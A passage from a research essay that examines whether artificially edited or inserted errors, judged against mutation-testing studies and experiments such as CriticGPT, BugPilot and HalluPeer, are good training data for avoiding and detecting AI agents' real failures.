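if one ignores logarithmic factors. The formula has an intuitive explanation. Correct labels push the model one way and wrong labels push it back, so the average push per pair is $(1-\epsilon)-\epsilon = 1-2\epsilon$. Random variation in the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of pairs, so half the push requires four times as many pairs. By this formula, 10% wrong labels call for about 1.6 times as much data as clean labels, 25% for four times as much, and 40% for 25 times as much. At 50% the labels contain no information.

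Suppose first that the preferences taught by harmless edits point in random directions and cancel out. If a share $h$ of the pairs is harmless, the average push is $1-h$, the same as with a noise rate of $h/2$. Where 10,000 clean pairs would have been enough, developers would need about 24,400 if 36% of the edits are harmless. Even a mediocre filter would make this noise manageable. The weaker judge would reduce the harmless share to 24% and the number of pairs needed to 17,300, and the stronger judge would reduce them to 2% and 10,400.

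Im and Li's experiments support the general pattern. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about two behaviours and swapped up to half of the labels at random. More labels could be swapped before accuracy fell for "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's vectors for the two kinds of statement were far apart, than for "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer together. An output and its edited copy probably have very similar vectors, so edited negatives may be among the data more sensitive to swapped labels, though Im and Li did not test them.

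The noise probably doesn't cancel out for edited negatives, because the original is always the preferred output. If the originals usually save to one folder and the edits usually change it, every such pair trains the model to prefer that folder. More data then strengthens this arbitrary preference. An agent trained this way might keep trying to save to its usual folder after the disk is full. Training could also cause likelihood displacement, as with Razin and colleagues' pairs of two refusals.

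### Harmless alone, harmful together

A better filter is the obvious remedy, but removing harmless edits also removes some that cause failures when combined. Saving the backup in the temporary folder does no harm by itself, and neither does emptying that folder at the end of the job, but together they delete the backup. A filter that judges each edit separately would probably discard both.

Suppose the agent makes each of these two choices independently in 10% of runs, so it makes both and loses the old records in 1% of runs. If an imperfect filter keeps a pair that marks using the temporary folder as bad, and training on that pair halves the agent's use of the folder, the losses fall to 0.5% of runs. A perfect filter would discard the pair, and the losses would stay at 1%.

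This protection is accidental, and a better filter makes it rarer. If a filter finds 47% of harmless edits, as ACH's judge did, both halves of a given harmful combination get through 28% of the time (0.53 × 0.53). If it finds 96%, both get through about once in 600 cases. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes on the two edits are independent.

Redundant safeguards cause the same problem. This version of the function that counts how many years a record is past the limit has two protections against negative results:

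```
def years_over(age):
    if age > 7:
        return max(age - 7, 0)
    return 0
```

| Version | Age 10 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0 |
| `if age > 7` becomes `if True` | 3 | 0 |
| `max(age - 7, 0)` becomes `age - 7` | 3 | 0 |
| Both changes | 3 | −2 |

Each protection makes the other unnecessary, so removing either one gives an equivalent mutant, but removing both gives a faulty program. Similarly, an agent might check for a court order when it selects records and again just before it deletes them. As long as nothing changes between the two checks, skipping only one of them does not change which records are deleted. A filter based only on outcomes would therefore discard both edits, leaving nothing in the training data to teach the agent to keep either check.

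Whether a filter keeps such edits depends partly on what it counts as a difference. Foster and colleagues used a standard called weak mutation, under which a mutant counts as different if it changes the program's internal state, even if its output stays the same. A filter using this standard would keep the edit that saves the backup in another folder. It would also keep the switch between two equally good archive folders, along with the arbitrary preference for one over the other.

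### What mutation research did with harmless pairs

Mutation researchers have combined equivalent mutants with others, mainly to get rid of them. If a tester merges an equivalent mutant with one that a test can kill, the result is usually killable, so testers don't have to waste time on the equivalent one. Madeyski and colleagues tried several ways of pairing mutants. For random pairing, scaling up their samples as before puts the share of equivalent mutants at 9% for Barbecue and 1% to 1.5% for the other libraries. They also cite Offutt's finding that only 0.53% to 1.4% of second-order mutants were equivalent.

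These counts do not show how often two equivalent mutants together make a killable one, but a rough estimate is possible for Barbecue. If 39% of its single mutants are equivalent, both halves of a random pair are equivalent about 15% of the time. If such pairs always stayed equivalent, at least 15% of all pairs should be equivalent, but the estimated share is only 9%. Two harmless changes may have done harm together in the missing pairs, though with samples of only 50, the gap could easily be chance. In the other three libraries, the estimated share of equivalent pairs is higher than this calculation predicts, so there is no sign of such harm.

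Other research excluded, by design, pairs of changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. Searches for strongly subsuming mutants cannot find them, because any test that kills the pair must also kill each part, and no test kills a harmless change (an equivalent mutant). Gopinath and colleagues' reassuring results for Java libraries do not cover such pairs either, because each of their patches, applied alone, made at least one test fail.

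Wong and colleagues' search could find these pairs if its solver were changed to look for combinations that fail a test even though each change passes every test on its own. Developers of an agent could keep the edits that their filter discards and simulate only pairs of those. If 36 of 100 edits are harmless, they would simulate 630 pairs instead of 4,950.

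## Whether artificial faults stand in for real ones

Even if a filter removed every harmless edit, the remaining edited negatives might still differ from models' real failures. Software researchers have the same worry about mutants, and have spent decades comparing them with bugs that programmers made. Mutants might look like real faults, the same tests might catch both, and tests that kill more mutants might find more real faults, but none of these guarantees the others.

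### What real faults look like

In *Mutations*, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) measured the size of bug fixes in more than 4,000 open-source projects in C, Java, Python and Haskell. Most fixes changed much more of the program than a typical mutation does.

*A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* gives reasons to think that comparing bug fixes with mutations exaggerates the difference between real and artificial faults. Earlier research found that about 40% of the issues developers label as bugs are really requests for improvements or other changes, and bug fixes often include unrelated edits. Counting changed tokens also inflates the difference, because a single mutation can change several tokens.

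That paper instead tried to rebuild real bugs from mutations, using 397 verified bugs from five Java projects. A search program started from the fixed code and applied one mutation after another, favouring chains that were short and had brought the code close to the buggy version. If a chain reaches the buggy version exactly, the bug is a mutant, and the length of the chain is its order. The paper concluded that programmers' code does seem to be nearly correct, but that the usual kinds of mutation cannot reliably reproduce real bugs. These mutations mainly lack a way to add method calls (instructions to run another part of the program) and blocks of code.

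Edited negatives can have the same gap. The edits in RISE replace, swap or delete something, but an agent can also fail by doing something extra, such as emptying a folder nobody asked it to empty.

### Different faults, same tests

A mutant may not need to resemble the real fault if the same tests catch both. The function `years_over` from earlier counts how many years a record is past the seven-year limit. Suppose the programmer forgot to check the limit, so the function always returns `age - 7`. A mutant of the correct function changes `return 0` to `return 1`.

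| Version | Age 10 | Age 7 | Age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct function | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Real fault: no check of the limit | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Mutant: `return 0` becomes `return 1` | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The mutant differs from the correct function by one character, while the real fault leaves out two lines. Yet a test with any age below 7 catches both, because both go wrong on records that are still within the limit. The only other test that kills the mutant uses a record exactly seven years old, and that test doesn't reveal the real fault.

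*Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, Briand and Labiche, 2005) compared mutants with real faults in Space, a program of about 6,000 lines from the European Space Agency with 38 known real faults. Across 5,000 random test suites of 100 tests each, a suite detected an average of 75% of the mutants and 77% of the real faults. Mutants and real faults were therefore about equally hard to detect in this program, but the similar averages do not show that the same tests caught both.

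They also used seven smaller programs in which people had inserted the faults by hand. On these programs, the average test suite detected 90% to 99% of the mutants but only 63% to 93% of the inserted faults. The people who prepared the programs wanted realistic faults but discarded about 38% of the proposed ones because too many tests detected them. Developers who keep only subtle edited negatives could likewise end up with errors subtler than a model's own.

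Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, matched mutants to individual bugs. They collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs and made 230,000 mutants of the fixed code. Developers who fix a bug usually add or strengthen a test so that it reveals the bug. If that test also kills a mutant that the rest of the suite misses, the mutant is coupled to the bug. They found at least one such mutant for 262 of the 357 bugs (73%).

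Some of this coupling comes from running more code. New tests that ran code no other test had run killed an average of 28 additional mutants, while those that ran no new code killed an average of only two, and 40% of the latter killed none.

Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021), in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?*, found a similar share at Google. They examined 1,502 high-priority bugs in four programming languages, using almost 400,000 mutants. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the tests on the buggy code but died once developers fixed the bug and added tests. The fixes were fairly large, with the median affecting about 46 lines in three files. This gives the general coupling effect some support beyond artificial faults, although a long fix may repair a single fault or include unrelated changes.

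The same paper also studies developers' testing habits, using almost 15 million mutants that Google generated over six years. The more often developers had seen surviving mutants in a file, the more tests they wrote for it and the fewer new mutants survived. This part of the paper did not measure whether the extra tests caught real bugs.

Gay and Salahirad (2023) set a stricter standard in *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* A mutant "strongly substitutes" for a bug if it makes exactly the same tests fail as the bug does, and for the same reasons. They made 32,002 mutants of the lines developers had changed to fix 144 bugs. Only 9.9% of the mutants met the standard, and 51% of the bugs had at least one that did. The 9.9% is a poor guide to mutation in general because 58% of the mutants came from a single operator (kind of change), which replaces a function's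 return value.

On a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is strong substitution, mutants with an inserted conditional operator, such as "not", had a median score of 6, against 2 for mutants with a replaced arithmetic operator. Just and colleagues also found that real bugs were most often coupled to mutants that change a condition or delete a statement. Gay and Salahirad suggest dropping mutation operators with low scores. A cutoff of 4 would have removed 81% of their mutants and raised the share that reproduced all the bug's test failures, with or without extra ones, from 19% to about 25%. Developers with records of real failures could similarly choose edited negatives by keeping the kinds of edit that reproduce those failures most often.

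### Bugs without a matching mutant

Just and colleagues examined the 95 bugs that had no coupled mutant. Stronger versions of existing operators, such as one that swaps two arguments of the same type, could have produced coupled mutants for 25 of them, and new operators could have done so for another seven. They saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, or 18% of all the bugs.

In 37 of these 63 cases, the programmer had used a wrong or oversimplified algorithm. Seven bugs were code that should not have been there. Others depended on unusual numbers. One program checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero. With 32-bit integers, 65,536 × 65,536 is too large to store and comes out as zero, so the check wrongly reports that one of the numbers is zero.

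Petrović and colleagues inspected 50 of their 459 uncoupled bugs and found no suitable mutation operator for 23. If the sample is typical, about 14% of all the bugs they studied have no suitable operator. They explain that mutation testing helps check whether a program carries out its algorithm correctly, but not whether it uses the right algorithm.

The database agent could fail in the same way by choosing a bad plan, such as backing up the database by exporting the records to a spreadsheet, which cannot hold the customers' attachments. It may carry out each step of that plan correctly. One small edit to a good trajectory will not produce this failure, because the edited trajectory keeps the good plan. RISE showed a similar limit in mathematics, where training reduced slips within a step but not misunderstandings of the problem.

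The true share of bugs without a matching mutant may be higher, because these studies include only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. Just and colleagues began with 1,179 candidate fixes and kept the 357 for which they could isolate the bug and reproduce it with a test. Their collection grew into Defects4J, a standard set of Java bugs that Gay and Salahirad also used, as did the rebuilding study. The agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than if each had collected its own bugs.

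### Does a higher score mean more bugs found?

A test suite's mutation score could predict how many real bugs it finds even if many bugs have no matching mutant. Just and colleagues checked this with 35,141 automatically generated test suites. For 194 bugs, some suites found the bug and others missed it. The researchers compared the scores of suites that found a bug with those of suites that missed it, counting only mutants in code that both suites ran. The suites that found the bug had significantly higher scores for 182 of the 194 bugs. Depending on the program, a suite that found the bug had the higher score 66% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

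However, they did not control for the number of tests, which averaged 21 per suite for one generator and almost 48,000 for another. Large suites tend to kill more mutants and find more bugs, which can create a correlation even if the mutants themselves are uninformative. Here is an invented example:

| Suite | Tests | Mutants killed | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 40% | 10% |
| B | 10 | 50% | 10% |
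| C | 100 | 80% | 50% |
| D | 100 | 90% | 50% |

Across all four suites, higher scores go with more bugs found, but the score makes no difference between suites of equal size. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found roughly this pattern with real bugs. The correlation between mutation score and bug detection largely vanished when they compared suites of the same size. An earlier study by Namin and Kakarla also found only a weak correlation for the Space program, using a different mutation tool from the one Andrews and colleagues used.

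In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) revisited the question with 11 language models. They ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote tests for 318 Java methods from Defects4J, once from the correct code and once from the buggy code, producing 101,123 tests in total. A suite counted as finding a bug if at least one test passed on the correct version and failed on the buggy one.

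The table gives the correlations across the 13 settings for tests that the models wrote from correct code. Branch coverage is the share of a program's possible decision outcomes that the tests exercise.

| Tests kept for each method | Mutation score and bugs found | Branch coverage and bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.863 | 0.861 |
| 3 | 0.702 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.695 | 0.855 |
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.858 |

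The correlation with mutation score remains fairly strong at every fixed suite size. Zhao and colleagues think size matters less here because a model writes each suite for one method, so the number of tests depends mostly on how much there is to check in that method. Earlier studies drew tests at random from a whole project, so a larger suite automatically covered more of the program.

These correlations come from only thirteen settings, though. Even if we treat the settings as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.863, and from about 0.2 to 0.9 for 0.695. Mutation scores also predicted bug detection no better than branch coverage did, and branch coverage takes less computation to measure. And more capable models may write tests that are better in every way, which would produce these correlations even if killing mutants had no particular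 connection to finding bugs.

The results for individual models are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 methods at random and compared the average mutation score with the share of bugs found. The correlation was 0.475 when they mixed test suites from all the models, but weak (below 0.4) within any single model. Averages over random draws correlate about as strongly as values for single methods, so when a model's tests kill many mutants of a method, they are not much more likely to find that method's real bug.

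For safety training, this is a reason to interpret comparisons between models cautiously. If the models that best distinguish edited negatives from good outputs also have the fewest real failures, general ability may explain both results, and training on more edited negatives may not reduce the failures.

### When the original is already wrong

All these correlations come from tests that the models wrote from correct code. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a method should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them differently. The buggy version returns "false" in that case. When given the correct version, a model wrote a test that expects "true", but when given the buggy version, it wrote one that expects "false", so the buggy code passes.

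For tests from buggy code, coverage correlated only weakly with finding the bug. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for these tests because they consider mutation testing inapplicable. Before counting killed mutants, a tester has to discard every test that fails on the original program. If that program has a bug, this removes the tests that reveal it.

Edited negatives also need a good original, because otherwise they can reinforce a compound failure. Suppose the database agent uses the wrong start date, 2012, in both the backup and the check, and an automatic filter accepts the trajectory because the counts match. An editor then tries to create a bad version by changing the backup's date to 2010, which happens to be correct. Now the counts differ and the agent stops, so the filter marks the edited version as worse. Training on this pair teaches the agent to prefer using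 the wrong date in both places over using the correct date in the backup alone.

An independent count of the records would prevent this, although even a correct final result can hide two errors that cancel out.

### Learning to make mutants from real bugs

If standard mutations miss many real bugs, a system could learn from real bugs instead. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe such a system, SMART, in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*. It splits a method into smaller pieces and prompts a language model to mutate each one, giving it similar examples from a collection of 130,000 real bugs. The researchers also trained every model except GPT-4o on 13,760 mutants that bug-revealing tests detect.

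On 1,991 Java bugs, Wang and colleagues report a "real bug detection rate" of 92.61% for SMART, compared with 57.86% for LLMut and 31.99% for LLMorpheus, two earlier methods that also use language models. They define the rate as the percentage of bug-revealing tests that also kill at least one generated mutant. However, nearly all their detailed results correspond to whole numbers of bugs. For example, 95.74% on one of the two benchmarks is 1,235 of its 1,290 bugs. The rate is therefore probably the share of bugs for which at least one bug-revealing test kills at least one mutant. It doesn't measure how many bugs a test suite found, because every bug in the study already had tests that reveal it.

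That is a much lower bar than the other studies set:

| Study | What has to happen | Share of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Just and colleagues | A bug-revealing test kills a mutant that the other tests miss | 73% |
| Petrović and colleagues | A mutant survives on the buggy code but dies after the fix | 70% |
| Gay and Salahirad | Exactly the bug-revealing tests kill a mutant, for the same reasons | 51% |
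| Wang and colleagues | A bug-revealing test kills a mutant, whatever the other tests do | 92% |

A mutant that crashes on every input would meet the last standard for any bug, since every test kills it.

A method can also raise its rate by producing more mutants. With the same six models, SMART produced 240,151 mutants and LLMut 119,646. The reported averages give more weight to runs with more mutants. If every bug counts equally, the rates are about 92% for SMART, 40% for LLMut and 26% for LLMorpheus. The fairest comparison is with the largest Qwen model, where LLMut produced slightly more mutants than SMART. The rates there are 94% for SMART and 80% for LLMut, so much of SMART's lead, but not all of it, comes from producing more mutants.

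The individual mutants were hardly more likely to die by a bug-revealing test. That share was 54.94% for SMART, 53.12% for LLMut and 52.23% for LLMorpheus. SMART did better on the Ochiai coefficient, which measures how closely two sets of failing tests agree. If $F_m$ is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and $F_b$ the set that fail on the buggy program, the coefficient is

$$\frac{|F_m \cap F_b|}{\sqrt{|F_m|\,|F_b|}}$$

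The score is 1 when the mutant and the real bug make exactly the same tests fail. If only one of 250 tests reveals the bug, a mutant that crashes on all 250 tests scores 0.06. SMART averaged 0.38, LLMut 0.26 and LLMorpheus 0.10, although some of SMART's lead may again come from producing mutants for more of the bugs.

Splitting methods into pieces contributed most to SMART's success, and once the system did that, the examples of real bugs added little. The mutants were useful even though fewer than 3% were identical to the real bug in question. Spreading faults over the whole program seems to matter more than making each one look authentic. The same could hold for edited negatives, in which case developers should insert errors at many different steps of a trajectory instead of perfecting a few.

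### The realism that training needs

For testing, a good mutant fails on the inputs where real faults fail and on few others. It doesn't need to resemble a real fault, because its purpose is to make the tester try those inputs. Many methods for creating realistic faults still aim for resemblance. *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults in Mutation Testing Studies* notes that these methods judge realism by measures such as the number of changed tokens, and questions whether such measures are suitable for assessing tests.

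Two faults that make the same tests fail can still be different problems for a language model. Garg and Degiovanni (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities*, tested 14 models on fixing 15 real security flaws and 41 artificial versions of them. Each artificial flaw made the same tests fail as the real one, with the same error messages. Only about 4% of the candidate artificial flaws did this. One real flaw let attackers reach restricted folders by putting dots in a web address, because the program did not check the finished address. The artificial version has the check but applies it to the wrong text.

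The models repaired the real flaws more successfully than the artificial ones, but realism may have little to do with it. The real flaws and their fixes were public, so the models may have seen them in training. Also, 28 of the 41 artificial flaws are versions of four real ones, so if those four are hard to repair, they lower the artificial average. The study does show that flaws causing identical test failures can differ in how hard they are for a model to repair.

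Resemblance matters even more when training a model to act. Suppose a model often omits the limit check when it writes `years_over`. The mutant with `return 1` would be a good stand-in for this fault when evaluating a test suite, since nearly every test that kills the mutant also reveals the missing check. But it would be a poor stand-in as the bad output in a DPO pair. Both outputs begin with the line `if age > 7:`, so that line cancels out of the loss, and the pair only trains the model to write 0 instead of 1 at the end. The bad output has to omit the check in order to train the model directly to include it.

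## Whether training on inserted errors carries over to a model's own errors

An inserted error can match a model's own mistake word for word and still teach the model little about that mistake. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a method borrowed from self-driving cars. A driving system trained only on good driving gradually drifted until it straddled the edge of its lane, because it had never learned to get back. Its developers fixed this by randomly shifting the camera's viewpoint during training and teaching the system to steer back. Wu and colleagues similarly inserted mistakes into worked solutions and trained language models to notice and correct them.

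### Errors that training covered and models still missed

The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, and two tasks: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. For each task, one copy of each model was trained only on correct solutions, and another on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four inserted errors.

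In one multiplication example, the correct step adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. The altered solution first gives 106,252, followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss covered this statement and the correction but not the wrong step, so training did not teach the model to make the error.

To make the inserted errors realistic, the researchers modeled six kinds of error, such as a wrong carry or a wrong digit, on mistakes that models made after ordinary training. To check the match on multiplication, they collected 100 solutions with errors from each model and generated 10,000 artificial errors for the step where each solution first went wrong. The artificial errors included the model's exact wrong step for 95% of Qwen's errors, 96% of Llama's and 99% of Gemma's. For 70% of Qwen's errors, more than 15% of the artificial errors were identical to the model's.

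In the main test, the error-trained copy continued a partial solution that ended in an error. The error counted as recognized if the copy wrote in its next step that there was a mistake, and as corrected if the step after that was right. Some of the errors were artificial, and others came from the copy trained on correct solutions.

| Model and task | Artificial errors recognized | Models' own errors recognized |
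|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Recognition fell steeply for every combination of model and task except Qwen on multiplication. Even in that case, the share of errors Qwen corrected fell from 99% to 40%.

Suppose a compound failure occurs when an agent makes two errors and notices neither. If it has a 94% chance of noticing each error, independently of the other, it misses both in 0.4% of cases. If the chance is 8%, it misses both in 85% of cases.

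The training raised final accuracy on multiplication by less than five points. On Sudoku, it raised accuracy by roughly ten points for Qwen and Llama but not at all for Gemma. Immediate self-correction cannot explain all of Qwen's gain on Sudoku, because a model that immediately recognizes 8% of its errors can gain at most eight points by fixing them. The training may also have made the model less likely to err in the first place, which is what matters for a model that takes actions.

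### Why coverage was not enough

Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch between the artificial errors and the context-dependent errors that a model tends to make. An artificial error falls on a random step, and the model can do most steps correctly, so it can detect the error by comparing the written number with the one it would have calculated. When the error is the model's own, its calculation gives the same wrong number, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

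Suppose the model normally gives 96,252 a probability of 98% and 106,252 a probability of 1%. An inserted 106,252 is then an unlikely step. But if the model has miscounted a carry, it might give 106,252 a probability of 80%, which makes the same wrong number a likely step. A model that learned only to flag a mistake after an unlikely step would do very well on inserted errors and badly on its own. The coverage figures could not reveal this problem, because they show whether the training errors included the same wrong number, not what probability the model gave it.

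This explanation fits how the models failed, although Wu and colleagues leave the exact mechanism open. On multiplication, Qwen sometimes admitted a mistake and then wrote the same wrong number again. They report that such repetitions made up 25% of its failed corrections, but they also say this happened almost every time the model recognized an error without fixing it, which would make the share closer to 60%. Neither adding randomness to the choice of words nor giving the admission and the correction more weight in training noticeably improved correction.

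They also considered whether checking was too hard. Checking a multiplication step takes about as much work as doing it, whereas checking a Sudoku move mostly means looking for clashes with other numbers. Yet Qwen recognized only 8% of its own errors in Sudoku, far fewer than in multiplication, so easy checking is not enough. Poor coverage may explain part of that drop, but the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication. Gemma's fall from 83% to 20% is better evidence that good coverage is not enough either, because the artificial errors covered 99% of its mistakes.

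The experiment has other limits. The models were tiny by current standards and the tasks were artificial. The errors treated as a model's own came from a copy of it with slightly different training. The test also gave no credit when a model noticed an error several steps later, as happened at least once. Wu and colleagues conclude that their results help explain why reinforcement learning works better, but did not train any model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

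The most important difference from training with edited negatives is that this training was supervised, meaning the model learned to imitate a given text. The loss skipped the wrong steps, whereas DPO directly lowers their probability. The results are therefore strong evidence about models trained to correct themselves, but only indirect evidence about models trained on preference pairs to avoid errors.

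### Inserted errors against the model's own

A small calculation shows how much the choice of bad output can matter for a model that acts. Suppose the database agent has to write the age limit for deleting records. The right number is 7, and the agent's usual mistake is 8. The inserted error is 6, which the agent almost never writes. In a simplified model, each number has a score, and its probability is proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$. Training on a pair raises the score of the right number by 1 and lowers the score of the wrong number by 1.

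| Number the agent writes | Before training | After training on 7 against 6 | After training on 7 against 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (right) | 70% | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| 8 (the agent's usual error) | 25% | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| 6 (the inserted error) | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Any other | 4% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The comparison is fair because the size of a DPO update depends on the margin, which grows equally fast for both pairs in this model. Training against the inserted error still more than halves the agent's usual error, but only because it makes the right number more likely, which training on good outputs alone would also do. Making the inserted error less likely contributes almost nothing, because its probability was already so low. In a real model, shared weights could make the result better or worse.

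RISE, which has the best available comparison on mathematics, found no such advantage for a model's own errors. Leaving the edited solutions out of training hurt performance about as much as leaving out the model's ordinary wrong ones. However, the edits imitated errors that such models make, so they may have been more like the model's own errors than like arbitrary inserted ones.

*BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that a coding agent inserted on purpose with bugs it caused by accident. The researchers told the agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, either to break a program or to add a feature without breaking anything. When a new feature made an existing test fail, they kept the result as an accidental bug.

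The researchers then took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained on about 5,600 successful repairs, and trained it on 1,200 more repairs of one kind of bug. They tested each model three times on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software.

| Further training | Average share solved | Solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 37.0% |
| Repairs of deliberate bugs | 49.9% | 33.0% |
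| Repairs of accidental bugs | 51.9% | 39.4% |

Training on accidental bugs gave a higher score, but the two-point difference is only about ten problems. The same supervised training on accidental bugs lowered the score of a smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, from 41.1% to 40.4%.

It is also unclear whether the lack of intent made the difference. The changes that caused accidental bugs were about ten times as long as those that caused deliberate ones, and affected about four files on average instead of one. Accidental bugs were harder to repair, with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeding 41% of the time, against 55% for deliberate bugs. The size and difficulty of the accidental bugs may have made them better training material. Both kinds of bug came from Claude rather than Qwen, the model being trained. Sonwane and colleagues suggest that in future work the model being trained could produce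 the bugs itself.

### What CriticGPT learned from inserted bugs

Inserted errors have worked better for training models that judge outputs. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model from OpenAI that reviews code and points out mistakes. Contractors put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and explained each one. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several reviews of the altered code, and those rankings served as the training signal for reinforcement learning.

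Raters preferred model-written reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. On natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made and a person had noticed, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. People also do better on natural bugs, which are easier to spot, so the difference between these figures does not measure how much skill the critic lost.

CriticGPT's training on inserted errors carried over to natural bugs. On these bugs, raters preferred its reviews to ChatGPT's 63% of the time. ChatGPT had received more training overall, so the researchers also compared CriticGPT with a version trained for a similar time on ordinary ChatGPT data. CriticGPT missed fewer serious problems on natural bugs than that version and raised fewer false ones.

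Critics trained only on reviews of unaltered code did much worse on both kinds of bug. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters often disagreed about which review was better when they had no known bug to look for. If so, inserted errors help partly because raters know where they are, and this advantage does not depend on how realistic the errors are.

Without an added search procedure that made its reviews longer, CriticGPT also learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A verifier for the database agent could similarly become good at spotting wrong dates but stop mentioning truncated files. The search procedure generated 28 candidate reviews and favoured longer ones that still scored well. It improved results on both kinds of bug.

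The evidence from McAleese and colleagues has two gaps that matter for compound failures. They did not investigate bugs spread over many lines, and their natural test bugs were ones that a person had already caught. They also tried an early critic on difficult programming-contest problems. For each problem, they sampled many solutions to find one that passed the tests and one that failed, then asked people to pick the correct one. The critic's reviews made no significant difference to people's accuracy. This may be because the critic had less computing time than the search for solutions, but the result suggests that a critic may not help people catch errors that survive a long selection process.

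McAleese and colleagues proposed training models to insert the bugs, hoping the bugs would look more like a model's own mistakes. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) follows this approach. One agent earns rewards for inserting valid bugs of suitable difficulty, and another learns to repair them. When a repair fails, the faulty result becomes a new exercise. These exercises are called higher-order bugs because they can contain the repairing agent's own mistake on top of the inserted one. The agent therefore practices on combinations of errors that nobody had to think of in advance.

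Asking an ordinary language model for realistic errors is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues tried this in early experiments, the model often wrote that it was making a mistake or produced an implausible one. Writing enough examples and instructions to control the errors was much the same work as writing an error generator by hand.

### Detectors tested on real errors

A test on inserted errors alone cannot show whether a verifier will work on errors a model makes on its own. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) makes this point about hallucination detectors, which look for false or unsupported statements in a model's output. A detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark, so it may change when the errors come from another source. The same caution applies to process reward models, which score each step of a solution. PRMBench, a benchmark covered by the survey *Sailing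 by the Stars* (2025), tests them on errors that a language model inserted and people checked.

Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran the more demanding test in *HalluPeer*. They trained detectors to find false claims in reviews of scientific papers. The only false claims they used for training were ones a language model had inserted into reviews from one AI conference. Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from another conference and found 20 with a false claim about the paper, such as the wrong name for a method. The table shows how many of those 20 reviews each detector flagged, and how many of the other 1,141 it flagged wrongly.

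| Detector | False claims found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 1,141 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 14 | 388 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after training | 16 | 264 |
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 19 | 337 |
| Qwen3-32B, after training | 20 | 252 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, no special training | 17 | 3 |

Training on inserted claims made both Qwen models better at detecting real ones. The larger model found only one more, but it raised 85 fewer false alarms, so it did not improve simply by flagging more claims.

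The larger detector's results on inserted and real errors differed mainly in false alarms. On reviews with inserted claims from the conference it had trained on, it found 88% of the faulty reviews and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones. On the real reviews, it wrongly flagged 22%. It found all 20 false claims there, but this is weak evidence that it did better on real reviews, because a detector that finds 88% would find all 20 about one time in 12.

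Real errors were also much rarer. Of the 272 reviews that the trained detector flagged, only 20 (7%) contained a false claim. Lin and colleagues suggest using the detector as a first filter before a person or a stronger model makes the final decision. A stronger model can be useful even without training on inserted errors. Claude raised only three false alarms, though it missed three false claims that the trained detector found.

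Detectors for images show a gap too. *HalluGen* (2025) studies image restoration, in which a model reconstructs a clean image from a degraded one and may add details that were never there. The researchers trained a small network on artificial additions and measured its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen faulty image higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 0.5.

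The detector's AUC was 0.91 for artificial additions that contradicted the degraded image, 0.77 for those consistent with it, and 0.73 for the outputs of real restoration models. The AUC on real outputs was therefore 0.18 lower than on the contradictory additions, but only 0.04 lower than on the consistent ones. If real additions are mostly consistent with the degraded image, the detector lost little when it moved from artificial to real errors. A developer who tested it only on contradictory additions would still have expected far better results on real outputs.

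Other evidence points the same way, though it doesn't measure the effect of training. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every AI paper-reviewing system tested did worse on real mistakes than on inserted contradictions, possibly because unnatural wording made some of the contradictions easier to spot. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of machine translation, cites Guerreiro and colleagues' argument that artificial errors differ fundamentally from real hallucinations, which can be completely detached from the source text.

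### Does it help to judge from outside?

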